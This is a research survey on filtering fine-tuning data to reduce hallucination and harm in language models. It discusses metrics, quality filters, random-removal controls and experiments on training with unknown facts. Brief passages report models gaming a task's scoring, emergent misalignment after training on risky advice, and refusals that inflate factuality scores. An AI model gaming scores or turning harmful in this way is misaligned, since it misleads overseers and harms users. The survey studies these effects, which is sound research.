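# Does filtering unchecked fine-tuning data reduce hallucination and harmful behaviour in language models?

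## What the question asks and how it can be tested

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to fit a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue any text fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions. To teach it to do so, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate target responses to a collection of prompts. Continual pretraining trains an existing model to predict the next word in more plain text, often to add depth in one field. The legal model in *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) went through continual pretraining and then SFT on 100,000 instruction-response pairs.

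Filtering means using a score or a rule to remove examples from a training set before training begins. Removing bad examples should intuitively make a model more truthful and less harmful. Testing this takes care, because the obvious experiment (filter the data, retrain, and compare with the old model) can show an improvement even when the filter is useless.

### Why so much of the data goes unchecked

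Fine-tuning data goes unchecked mainly because there is so much of it. One public SFT collection, the Tulu 3 pool, holds 939,000 examples, according to *H-MSAE* (2026), a paper on data selection. Careful human checking is also expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 per text to check short machine-written biographies claim by claim. At that price, checking the Tulu 3 pool once would cost almost $3.8 million. This is only a rough estimate, because many of the pool's examples would need a different kind of check.

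Much of the material was also originally written for other purposes. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), early instruction data for coding models came from code comments on GitHub and user questions on StackExchange. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically turns web documents into instruction-answer pairs at the scale of pretraining and uses a judge model (a language model that grades text) to screen the output.

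Few developers use such data with no screening. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes automatic filters for truncated answers, unsuitable licences and, in areas such as mathematics and code, wrong results. Each phase removed between 0 and 1% of most of the data. A format rule that catches truncated answers will miss a false date in a tidy paragraph. Other problems that get through include facts the model does not know, openly harmful text, harmless-looking text that weakens refusals, wrong answers and low-quality web prose, and a format rule will miss several of these too.

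### Measuring hallucination

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. This covers both factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A model makes a factuality error if it names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, since the capital is Riyadh. It makes a faithfulness error if it departs from text that the user supplied. For example, a model given a passage on how plastic harms marine life might answer that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, which may well be true, but the passage doesn't mention recycling.

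A model can be good at avoiding factuality errors and bad at avoiding faithfulness errors, or the reverse. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on both. They found that o3 scored higher on answering questions from memory (57% against about 31%), but Gemini scored higher on staying within a supplied document (70% against 36%). So a filter that reduces factuality errors may not reduce faithfulness errors.

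The simplest measure of factuality is accuracy on closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or a search engine. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) use it as a stand-in for hallucination in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Their test facts do not appear in the fine-tuning set, so a drop in accuracy means that the model has become worse at using what it learned in pretraining. Short questions are easy to grade, but the answer keys need checking. SimpleQA, a 4,326-question benchmark introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), contained wrong reference answers, and *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced it with a cleaned set of 1,000 questions.

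Whether gains on short answers carry over to long ones is an open question. Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography were wrong more often than early ones, an error that a one-line answer never has room for. Their own measure, FActScore, splits a response $y$ into a list $A_y$ of atomic claims, each stating one piece of information, and checks every claim against a reference source $C$ such as Wikipedia:

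$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

If Wikipedia supports seven of a biography's ten claims, $f(y)$ is 70%. The model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023.

Min and colleagues average the score only over the prompts that a model answers, and they warn that a model can raise its score by refusing often or by making fewer claims. Some later work counts a refusal as a perfect answer. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on ordinary responses and then on responses stripped of claims that the base model could not recall. On 500 biographies the score rose from 34.1 to 76.4. But the second model refused 252 of the 500 prompts, against 4 for the first, and each refusal received full marks. Without the refusals, the averages are about 34 and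 52. The gain is still substantial, but it is less than half of the reported one, and the total number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this and add that almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the first model had hallucinated.

The extreme case is a test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), where abstaining is the correct response to all 100 questions, so a program that only printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%.

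Accuracy alone has the opposite flaw, because it favours models that guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a model scores higher on average by guessing than by declining. On Cheng and colleagues' closed-book questions, GPT-5 mini answered 16% correctly, declined 68% and got about 16% wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 31% correctly, declined 5% and got about 64% wrong. Gemini was well ahead on accuracy, although it gave roughly four times as many wrong answers. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found two models that each described 38.8% of its subjects correctly, but one hallucinated on 30% of the subjects and the other on 59%, because the first refused more often. A study of filtering should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

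### Measuring harmful behaviour

Experimenters measure harm in two main ways. One is to send the model harmful requests and measure the share it complies with, called the attack success rate (ASR). For example, Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* reports the rate of harmful responses to 120 prompts held out from training, as graded by another model (the training data were preference pairs, not SFT examples). Refusals distort this measure too. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so the ASR means little without a count of the harmless requests the model also refuses.

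The other way is to ask ordinary open questions and look for harmful answers. This matters because training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, can produce harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) uses the standard procedure, in which the model answers 56 questions 20 times each and a judge model rates every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Answers that score above 50 for coherence count as coherent, and those that also score below 30 for alignment count as misaligned. After fine-tuning on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned.

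Standard multiple-choice medical tests did not detect the damage. All of Epifano's models scored within one point of the original on these tests, while the judged quality of their written medical advice differed by more than fifty points. The 56 questions also failed to detect one kind of bad behaviour. Epifano trained another model on examples of gaming a task's scoring, and it learned to do this, but its rate of misaligned answers to the questions never rose above 1.4%.

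### Four premises

The claim that filtering helps is really four claims:

1. (Cause) Some examples in the training set make the model more prone to falsehood or harm.
2. (Detection) A filter can find those examples.
3. (Removal) Training without them improves behaviour more than training without the same number of examples drawn at random.
4. (Cost) The loss of the useful data that goes out with them is acceptable.

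Bad data can cause some falsehoods without causing all of them, and some do arise without it. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model which fits its training text well will produce errors even if the text contains none. Birthdays are the clearest case, since no pattern links a person to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear there exactly once, we should expect the base model to give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. Filtering the SFT data does not reduce these errors unless the model also learns to refuse.

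Cause and Detection can both hold while Removal fails. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* gives a preliminary example. The team fine-tuned a Gemini base model on 10,000 prompts with answers from a stronger Gemini model, and the fine-tuned model often expressed doubt that the year was really 2026. The team suspected 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date. Replacing those answers with answers from a different source removed the behaviour, which suggests the team had found examples that mattered. But dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect, apparently because related behaviour in the remaining answers was enough to produce the trait.

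How much filtering harms a model is partly a matter of judgement. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, the average score on general tests, which include coding and mathematics, fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. The larger loss was in biographies, where the number of supported claims halved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

### Ranking the evidence

Correlation is the weakest evidence. Becker and colleagues' ordinary fine-tune scores 34.1 on the same biographies, while the official instruction-tuned version of the model they used scores 79.3. The two differ in the amount and content of their data and in later training stages, so we cannot attribute the gap to any one of these differences.

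Studies that test detection without retraining a model provide somewhat better evidence. They show that a filter flags known bad examples, often with impressive accuracy, which supports Detection but doesn't test Removal.

The next step is to retrain the model on the filtered data and compare it with a model trained on the full set. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing the highest-scoring examples lowered misalignment, and that training on those examples alone raised it. The second result is stronger evidence that the examples themselves affect misalignment, because using a smaller training set might lower misalignment but is unlikely to raise it.

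The strongest evidence comes from retraining a model on the filtered data and comparing it with a random-removal control, which is a second model trained after the same share of examples has been removed at random. Suppose a developer has 10,000 training examples, of which 1,000 contain bad financial advice. Filter A is meant to detect bad advice but reacts to spelling mistakes, which are equally common in good and bad examples. Filter B does detect bad advice. Each filter removes 4,000 examples, and each model then trains for one pass over the remaining 6,000, with ten examples per step.

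| Training set (invented figures) | Bad examples left | Training steps | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| After filter A | 600 of 6,000 | 600 | 13% |
| After random removal | 600 of 6,000 | 600 | 13% |
| After filter B | 100 of 6,000 | 600 | 5% |

Misalignment is a third lower with filter A than with the full set, but random removal lowers it just as much, and 10% of the remaining data is still bad. The rate fell because the model trained for fewer steps and so moved less far from its starting point. If the developer trained on filter A's 6,000 examples for the full 1,000 steps, the rate might well return to 20%. Filter B's rate is 15 points below the full set's, but only the 8 points between 13% and 5% are due to its choice of examples.

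Rosser and Lee tested a similar case in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats, then used several methods to remove half of the combined data and retrained.

| Method of removal | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
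| Gradient-based filter | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation-based filter | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.00% |

The gradient-based filter, which scores an example by how much training on it would change the model, appears to cut misalignment by a third, but random removal achieves nearly three quarters of that cut. The remaining gap of 1.8 points is small enough to be sampling noise, given that each model produced about 800 answers. The judge model's advantage is clear. In the table, the activation-based filter, which uses the model's internal signals, caught fewer bad examples than the gradient-based one but left half as much misalignment, so detection alone is a poor guide to how well a filter reduces misalignment. On ordinary SFT data with no planted bad examples, Rosser and Lee's filters generally failed to beat random removal on the behaviours they tested, with refusal as the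 main exception.

Such comparisons need several training runs per condition, including the control, because results vary between runs. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), one model's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 8.8% to 27.8% when one of 1,200 examples was deleted. The content of that example is very unlikely to explain the increase, and variation between runs is a more likely cause.

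That makes the control expensive, which is probably partly why many studies omit it. The control has already overturned results in the neighbouring field of data selection, where the aim is a generally more capable model. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compared published selection methods with five random draws of 10,000 examples and found none significantly better than random. *Chasing Random* (2024) found that methods that win on one dataset or budget can do worse than random sampling on another. However, *H-MSAE*, choosing 50,000 examples from the Tulu 3 pool, beat both a random draw and the full set.

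## What automatically collected training sets contain, and what quality filters select

The selection methods that did not reliably beat random selection are all designed to pick good examples from a large pool. Whether they could also reduce hallucination or harm depends on what the pools contain and which property the methods score. Most of the data in these pools comes from logged conversations, web pages and the output of other language models.

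### Logged conversations

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of one million conversations that about 210,000 people had with 25 language models on a free website. WildChat is about the same size and contains conversations with ChatGPT from users who got free access in exchange for letting researchers log their chats.

Such logs show what people ask, including a good deal of sexual and abusive material. Zheng and colleagues ran every message through OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier that scores text for categories such as sexual content, harassment and violence. It flagged at least one message in each of 54,427 conversations, about 5% of the total. The true share is probably higher. On a small hand-labelled test, the tool scored 0.36 on F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms), against 0.71 for GPT-4. But that test overstates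 the tool's weakness, because its toxic messages were ones an earlier version had missed.

The 5% is also not the share of bad training examples, because in SFT the model imitates the responses, and a flagged conversation may contain only a harmful request followed by a refusal. With Llama-2-13B-chat, 831 conversations had a flagged user message but only 53 had a flagged response. With Vicuna-33B, an open model without safety training, 7,083 had a flagged user message and 6,721 had a flagged response.

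Each conversation comes with moderation scores but no label for factual errors, and nearly half of the conversations are with a single 13-billion-parameter model from 2023. Zheng and colleagues sorted prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics. Two topics contained many prompts built on the same template, possibly submitted by scripts, but they did not count these templated prompts.

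### Question-answer pairs from web pages

The web offers far more material. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) collects about 198 million question-answer pairs in 104 languages. Its main use is training search systems, but it gives an idea of the raw material available for fine-tuning. The first *WebFAQ* (2025) cites earlier work that found the vast majority of such pairs sensible and answerable. However, some answers that work on a company's website, such as "Yes, on all our plans", may be useless in a training set because they make little sense away from the page.

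In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mined the web for SFT data. They trained a classifier to recognise pages like those on quiz sites, narrowed a web crawl to 18 million pages, and had a language model extract question-answer pairs, which only 30% of the pages contained. The 5 million extracted pairs still included irrelevant text and formatting faults, and many answers had no explanation. Two language models then cleaned up the pairs and added missing steps, which brought the total to 10 million.

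Human annotators compared 50 rewritten pairs with the originals and judged 78% of them improved, but found that the rewriting had introduced a hallucination in 10%. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%, and this figure does not count mistakes that were already on the web page. Training on this data still raised the score of Mistral 7B, an open base model, from 11.2% to 36.7% on a test of competition mathematics, so a rise in task accuracy does not show that the training data were clean.

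Other projects report similar faults. *Not All Documents Are What You Need for Extracting Instruction Tuning Data* (2025) lists bad formatting, missing answers, and mismatched questions and answers in pairs extracted by a 72-billion-parameter model. In *VisualWebInstruct* (2025), which combines text with images, Google's Gemini rejected 60,305 of 421,320 mined pairs (14.3%). Gemini was checking whether the questions were valid and the images relevant, so this is not an estimate of how many answers were false.

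### Model-written sets and mixtures

The Alpaca dataset (2023) contains 52,002 instructions with answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Model-written answers are nearly always fluent, which makes their errors harder to spot. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) estimated the error rate in one small project's synthetic data. A judge model checked 40 randomly chosen training answers against outside sources and found a clearly false claim in 11 of them (27.5%). Including less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, raised the count to 16 (40%). Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 16% to 55%, and no human checked the judge's verdicts.

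Some training sets also contain duplicates. *FiNE* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated instructions in two model-written sets, Magpie and WizardLM, probably because a model writing new instructions has no access to the ones it has already written. The paper gives examples but not the overall share of instructions that are repeated.

Large mixtures combine these sources. Tulu 3, with 939,343 examples, includes real requests from WildChat, specialised sets for subjects such as mathematics, and prompts written by GPT-4o. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) audited Tulu 3 and SmolTalk, a similar mixture of about 1.1 million examples, in *Fixing It in Post*. They used Llama 3.3 70B to grade the data and a separate classifier to label its safety. Llama graded more than 80% of the prompts in both sets as good or excellent and about 10% as poor or very poor, usually because they were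 unclear or lacked context.

The classifier labelled 97% of Tulu 3 and 99% of SmolTalk as safe. The remaining 3% of Tulu 3 is about 28,000 examples. Some of these may be harmful requests with proper refusals, which belong in a training set, and others may be examples that the tagging software failed to process. The audit did not check claims against outside sources, so it gives no factual error rate for either mixture.

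### Four properties called quality

These measurements concern different things. Fluency means that the text reads well and is complete. Correctness means that its claims are true. Harmlessness means that it does not help or encourage anyone to do harm. Familiarity is how closely an example agrees with what the model would already say. An example can have any three of these properties and lack the fourth:

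| Invented training answer | Fluent | Correct | Harmless | Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A garbled sentence naming Paris as the capital of France | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clear statement that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clear, accurate advice on breaking into a neighbour's house | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A clear, accurate statement of the year a village library opened | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

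The second row assumes a base model that has learned the common myth about the Great Wall. Familiarity always depends on the model. The library's opening date, for example, is unfamiliar to most models but familiar to one whose pretraining text repeated it often, so no single familiarity figure can describe Tulu 3. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples with entirely harmless text can still weaken a model's refusals.

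Djuhera and colleagues found almost no correlation between their safety labels and their quality scores, which is some evidence that safety and quality are largely unrelated in real data. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nearly every example was labelled safe and so the safety labels varied little.

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* that selecting for quality can make training data less familiar to the model, because the best answers often contain expert detail that a small base model is less likely to know. If so, a quality filter could raise the proportion of unfamiliar facts in a training set.

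### How the early quality filters worked

The simplest method is to have people choose the examples. LIMA, a 2023 project, fine-tuned a model on about 1,000 hand-picked examples, and its success encouraged the view that a little good data is better than a lot of mediocre data. People can check 1,000 examples for both truth and harm, but hand-picking does not scale to a dataset like Tulu 3, which is about 1,000 times as large.

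Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT instead of people to judge the data. They asked it to rate the accuracy of each Alpaca answer from 0 to 5, given the instruction, and kept the 9,229 examples rated 4.5 or higher, which were 18% of the set. The rejected answers were not necessarily wrong. Most were rated at least 4, since about 39,000 examples passed when the threshold was 4.0. ChatGPT gave high ratings about as rarely to Dolly, a set written by Databricks employees, where only 2,996 of the 15,000 examples were rated 4.5 or higher.

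Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA base models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, separately on the selected examples, on all of Alpaca, and on about 9,000 examples drawn at random. GPT-4 compared answers on four sets of test prompts and rated the models trained on the selected examples above both alternatives. When people compared answers to 160 prompts, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on the selected examples won 63 times against the one trained on all of Alpaca, tied 64 times and lost 33.

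Filtering clearly improved results measured by preference, but it slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and the test closest to factual knowledge. The smaller model scored 38.8% after training on the selection, 40.9% after training on all of Alpaca and 36.9% after training on the random draw. The larger model's scores followed the same order. The filter chose better examples than random selection did, but not by enough to make up for the smaller training set.

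Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced, needs no judge. It uses a language model's loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the words that actually came next. The score compares the average loss on an answer $A$ when the model has the instruction $Q$ in front of it with the loss when it has only the answer:

$$\text{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

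Suppose the loss on an answer is 3.0 without the question. If it falls to 1.8 with the question, the IFD is 0.6, and the question has made the answer much easier to predict. If it rises to 3.3, the IFD is 1.1, and the answer probably belongs to a different question. Practitioners usually discard examples that score 1 or more and keep the highest-scoring of the rest, on the theory that a model learns most from examples that are still difficult for it.

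The method is still in use. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), which selects training data for the chip-design language Verilog, discards every example with an IFD score of 1 or more. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) calculates IFD from perplexity, the exponential of the loss, instead of the loss. The cutoff is still 1, but the two versions can rank examples differently.

IFD is good at catching mismatched pairs, which are a problem in web data, but it is a poor test of truth. If an answer says a bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1932, the two losses will be almost the same as for the correct answer. IFD also doesn't detect harm, since a clear reply to a harmful request matches the request well. Keeping the highest-scoring examples might favour unfamiliar facts, because a date the model doesn't know stays hard to predict even when the model is given the question. This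 effect may be small or absent in practice, since a model that Si and colleagues trained on the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD wrote somewhat more accurate biographies than one trained on the full set.

### What later comparisons found

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection methods on larger pools, choosing up to 2.5 million examples from nearly 6 million. Many published methods did worse than random selection, and their performance fell as the pool grew. The main exception was RDS+, which picks examples whose internal representations in a model resemble those of sample tasks. RDS+ finds relevant examples, but they can still be false.

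Djuhera and colleagues used their audit to build a better mixture. They first took samples of about 100,000 examples each from Tulu 3 and SmolTalk and kept only the examples with excellent prompts and high-scoring responses, about 80,000 in total. A model trained on this selection did worse than models trained on either sample on a coding test and on a test of following precise instructions. The filter had changed the mix of tasks as well as the quality. For example, requests for information made up 25% of Tulu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk but only 12% of the selection. Relaxing the thresholds to bring back 3,000 examples from under-represented tasks restored the coding score but not the instruction-following score.

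Applying the second recipe to the full sets produced TuluTalk, which has 808,000 examples. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6% over 14 benchmarks after training on TuluTalk, 51.4% after training on SmolTalk and 50.3% after training on Tulu 3. That is a good result for a smaller set, but the lead over SmolTalk is tiny. The comparison did not include a random blend of the two sources at the same size, so the gain over Tulu 3 may come from mixing in SmolTalk rather than from filtering.

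One of the 14 benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tests whether a model endorses common misconceptions. The model scored 46.4% with Tulu 3, 55.7% with SmolTalk and 53.2% with TuluTalk, the filtered mixture of the two. The two sources differed by nine points, and an unfiltered mixture might also have scored between them.

### A quality filter on a hallucination test

Most studies in this literature report preference scores or task accuracy, and neither is a good substitute for measuring hallucination. A judge comparing two answers may favour the more detailed one without checking each detail. In a multiple-choice test, the model doesn't have to write a paragraph in which it could invent something.

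He and colleagues tested quality filters on both general quality and hallucination, which is unusual. They fine-tuned a Chinese base model, Yi-1.5-9B, on different selections from the Chinese version of Alpaca-GPT4, which has 48,818 examples with answers by GPT-4. AlignBench measures the general quality of answers, and HalluQA measures the share of 450 deliberately tricky questions that the model answers without hallucinating. Higher scores are better on both.

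| Training data | AlignBench | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 4.12 | 46.00% |
| Random selection | 4.19 | 47.33% |
| AlpaGasus selection | 4.29 | 42.89% |
| FiNE filter | 4.40 | 47.11% |
| FiNE filter, then improved answers | 4.51 | 52.00% |

The AlpaGasus selection scored higher than the random selection on general quality (AlignBench) but worse on hallucination (HalluQA). The HalluQA difference is 20 questions out of 450, with one reported score per condition, so it may be noise. Still, these results show no sign that selecting for quality reduced hallucination. The FiNE selection had the best AlignBench score of the three but only matched the random selection on HalluQA.

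One possible reason is that a filter based on judge models' scores may throw out questions with a false premise, even when the answer corrects it, and HalluQA contains many misleading questions. He and colleagues observed that judge models tend to give low scores to complex or unreasonable instructions, whose answers are often inaccurate or unhelpful. The FiNE filter therefore rates the instruction's reasonableness and difficulty separately from the answer's accuracy. It keeps unreasonable instructions if the answer is accurate. It also keeps reasonable but difficult instructions even if the answer is wrong, because a later stage is meant to repair the answer.

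In that later stage, GPT-4 writes its own answer to each remaining instruction, compares it with the original and keeps the better one. This added about five points on HalluQA, far more than filtering had. The size of this gain is uncertain because the same version of GPT-4 wrote the new answers and graded the test. Google DeepMind's team similarly found that replacing the answers to its date-related prompts worked, while dropping the prompts did not.

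Safety is even less well covered. None of the 14 benchmarks that Djuhera and colleagues used measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, and neither do the preference tests and benchmarks used to evaluate AlpaGasus. A quality filter might remove some harmful answers, but it might also remove refusals, since a judge that rewards helpfulness could easily give "I can't help with that" a low score.

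## Why training on unfamiliar facts produces false answers

If quality filters raise the proportion of unfamiliar facts in a training set, the effect of those facts on the model matters. Most later work on this effect builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-M, a Google base model, on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company, drawn from the public database Wikidata. They varied how many of the questions the model could already answer correctly before fine-tuning. The training answers all came from the database, so the experiment did not test the effect of errors in the data.

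### Sorting facts by what the model knows

A single question is a poor test of what a base model knows, because the answer can change with the text around the question. In the procedure that Gekhman and colleagues call SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), the experimenter therefore puts each question to the model in ten different prompts, each of which begins with four randomly chosen solved examples. For every prompt the model gives one greedy answer, in which it always picks the most probable next word, and 16 sampled answers, in which less probable words sometimes appear. The resulting 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers place the fact in one of four categories:

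| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct |

Unknown facts are common. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the same categories to about 169,000 questions and found that 42% of the facts were Unknown to Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and 40% to Meta's LLaMA3-8B. The label also seems fairly reliable, since only about 3% of the Unknown facts moved to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown after the team fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on other facts.

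SliCK compares the model's answers with the training answer, so it also labels a false training answer as Unknown if the model would never give it. The further effects of training on claims that contradict what the model has already learned belong in the discussion of wrong answers.

### Unknown facts are learned late and do harm once learned

Gekhman and colleagues trained models on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, then tested each model on facts that were not in its training set. Models trained on a higher share of Unknown facts had lower test accuracy, and the gap widened as training went on.

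The models fitted Unknown examples (learned to give their training answers) much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy on held-out questions peaked, a model had typically fitted most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. As it fitted more of the Unknown examples, its accuracy on other facts fell.

To measure the two effects, they fitted a linear equation to the results. If $N$ is the size of the training set, $K$ the number of known examples the model has fitted and $U$ the number of Unknown examples it has fitted, then test accuracy in per cent is roughly

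$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

In a set of 1,000 examples, half known and half Unknown, the model might have fitted 90% of the known examples (450) and 10% of the Unknown ones (50) early in training. The equation then gives 36.9 + 3.3 − 0.4, or about 39.8%. Once the model has fitted all the examples, it gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15, or 36.4%, which is slightly worse than the 36.9% for a model that has fitted none. The equation is a fit to one design, with one model and one type of question, and there is no reason to expect the same coefficients elsewhere.

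### Filtering compared with early stopping

A set with more Unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so its lower score might come from a shortage of useful examples. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by removing the Unknown examples from each mixed set and training on the rest, which also tests filtering directly.

Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks. But after 50 epochs (complete passes through the data), models trained on the filtered sets did much better than those trained on the unfiltered sets.

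The equation gives a similar picture. If we remove the Unknown half of the 1,000 examples and the model fits all 500 that remain, then keeping $N$ at 1,000 gives about 40.6%. That is less than one point above the model that stopped early on the full set, and about four points above the model that fitted everything. (This stretches the equation a little, since every set behind it was the same size.)

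The test did not include a control that removed examples at random. Removing a random half of the data would still leave half of the remaining examples Unknown, and long training would fit those too, so the smaller training set probably does not explain the benefit.

### A replication on open models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned the models on only the two extreme categories, with 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested them on other HighlyKnown facts. A wrong answer in this test is therefore one the model got right before fine-tuning.

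In the first one or two epochs, the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96% however long they trained. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11 to 12 points when trained with the Unknown facts.

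Accuracy fell more on less securely known facts. The small model's accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%. A test that covers only securely known facts will therefore underestimate the damage.

Early stopping looks less dependable in other experiments. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. They used continual pretraining to teach a model the facts about 2,000 of these people and left the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. When every birth-year question was about an unknown person, accuracy on the birth years of known people outside the fine-tuning set fell from 54.9% to 25.2%, even though all the other questions were about known people.

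After one epoch, the model had lost about half its accuracy on the affected attribute, averaged over the four attributes. A model with 32 billion parameters lost about 74% in one epoch. Stopping training after the first epoch would not have prevented these losses.

The damage depended most on whether a whole type of fact was unknown. When Dang and colleagues made only some of the birth-year examples unknown, the damage was much smaller if they kept the known birth-year examples in the set than if they removed them. A filter that discards easy examples could therefore increase the damage by removing the known facts that limit it.

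Training length matters in continual pretraining too. In one test, Dang and colleagues cut the number of examples per update from 16 to 1, so the same data produced many more updates. Accuracy on birth years fell from 56.0% to 1.9% for the model trained on unknown birth years, and from 65.5% to 41.9% for the model trained only on known facts.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found damage even earlier. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned them on new people. The models' knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. This differs from the pattern in which harm appears after a model has fitted the new facts. One possible reason is that these models had no new format to learn. A base model improves at the start of fine-tuning because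 it is learning how to answer questions, and that improvement can hide early losses.

### Why the best-known facts are not the best training data

Gekhman and colleagues compared training sets drawn from a single category and found that MaybeKnown facts worked better than HighlyKnown ones, the facts the model knows best. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts reached 43.6% accuracy on the full test set, against 40.5% for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts. Both did almost perfectly on HighlyKnown test facts. The difference came mainly from MaybeKnown test facts, where the first model scored about 70% and the second about 60%.

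A likely explanation is that HighlyKnown examples teach the model very little about retrieving facts that it produces only under some prompts. Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on HighlyKnown facts can make such retrieval worse. Their small model began with about 15 to 17% accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts. Training on HighlyKnown facts alone cut this to 4 or 5%, while training on the mixed set, which included Unknown facts, left it at about 14%. The researchers suggest that the model adapts to retrieving easily reached facts and gets worse at retrieving the rest. So a strict filter that keeps only what the model certainly knows can preserve its recall of those facts while weakening its recall of facts it knows less well.

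MaybeKnown facts are not harmless either. Li and colleagues trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts and then sorted all the facts again:

| Change after training on MaybeKnown facts | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| WeaklyKnown facts that rose to a higher category | 31% | 43% |
| HighlyKnown facts that fell to a lower category | 21% | 14% |

Sorting the same facts twice gives slightly different categories even without training, because the procedure relies on random prompts and sampling. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the sorting on the untrained model and concluded that training caused a substantial part of the change in categories.

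Including a known fact in the training set can also protect that fact. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 pairs of biological terms and database identifiers that a model already answered correctly.

Fine-tuning on such pairs caused the model to get 24 of the 43 wrong. By the paper's estimate, the model was 90% less likely to get a pair wrong if it was in the training set. With only 43 pairs, the size of this effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding on keeping known examples.

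### Preventing the damage without removing examples

Filtering out new facts is a drawback if the developer wants the model to learn them. It also requires testing the model on every fact, which a developer may prefer to avoid. Kaplan and colleagues tried two alternatives.

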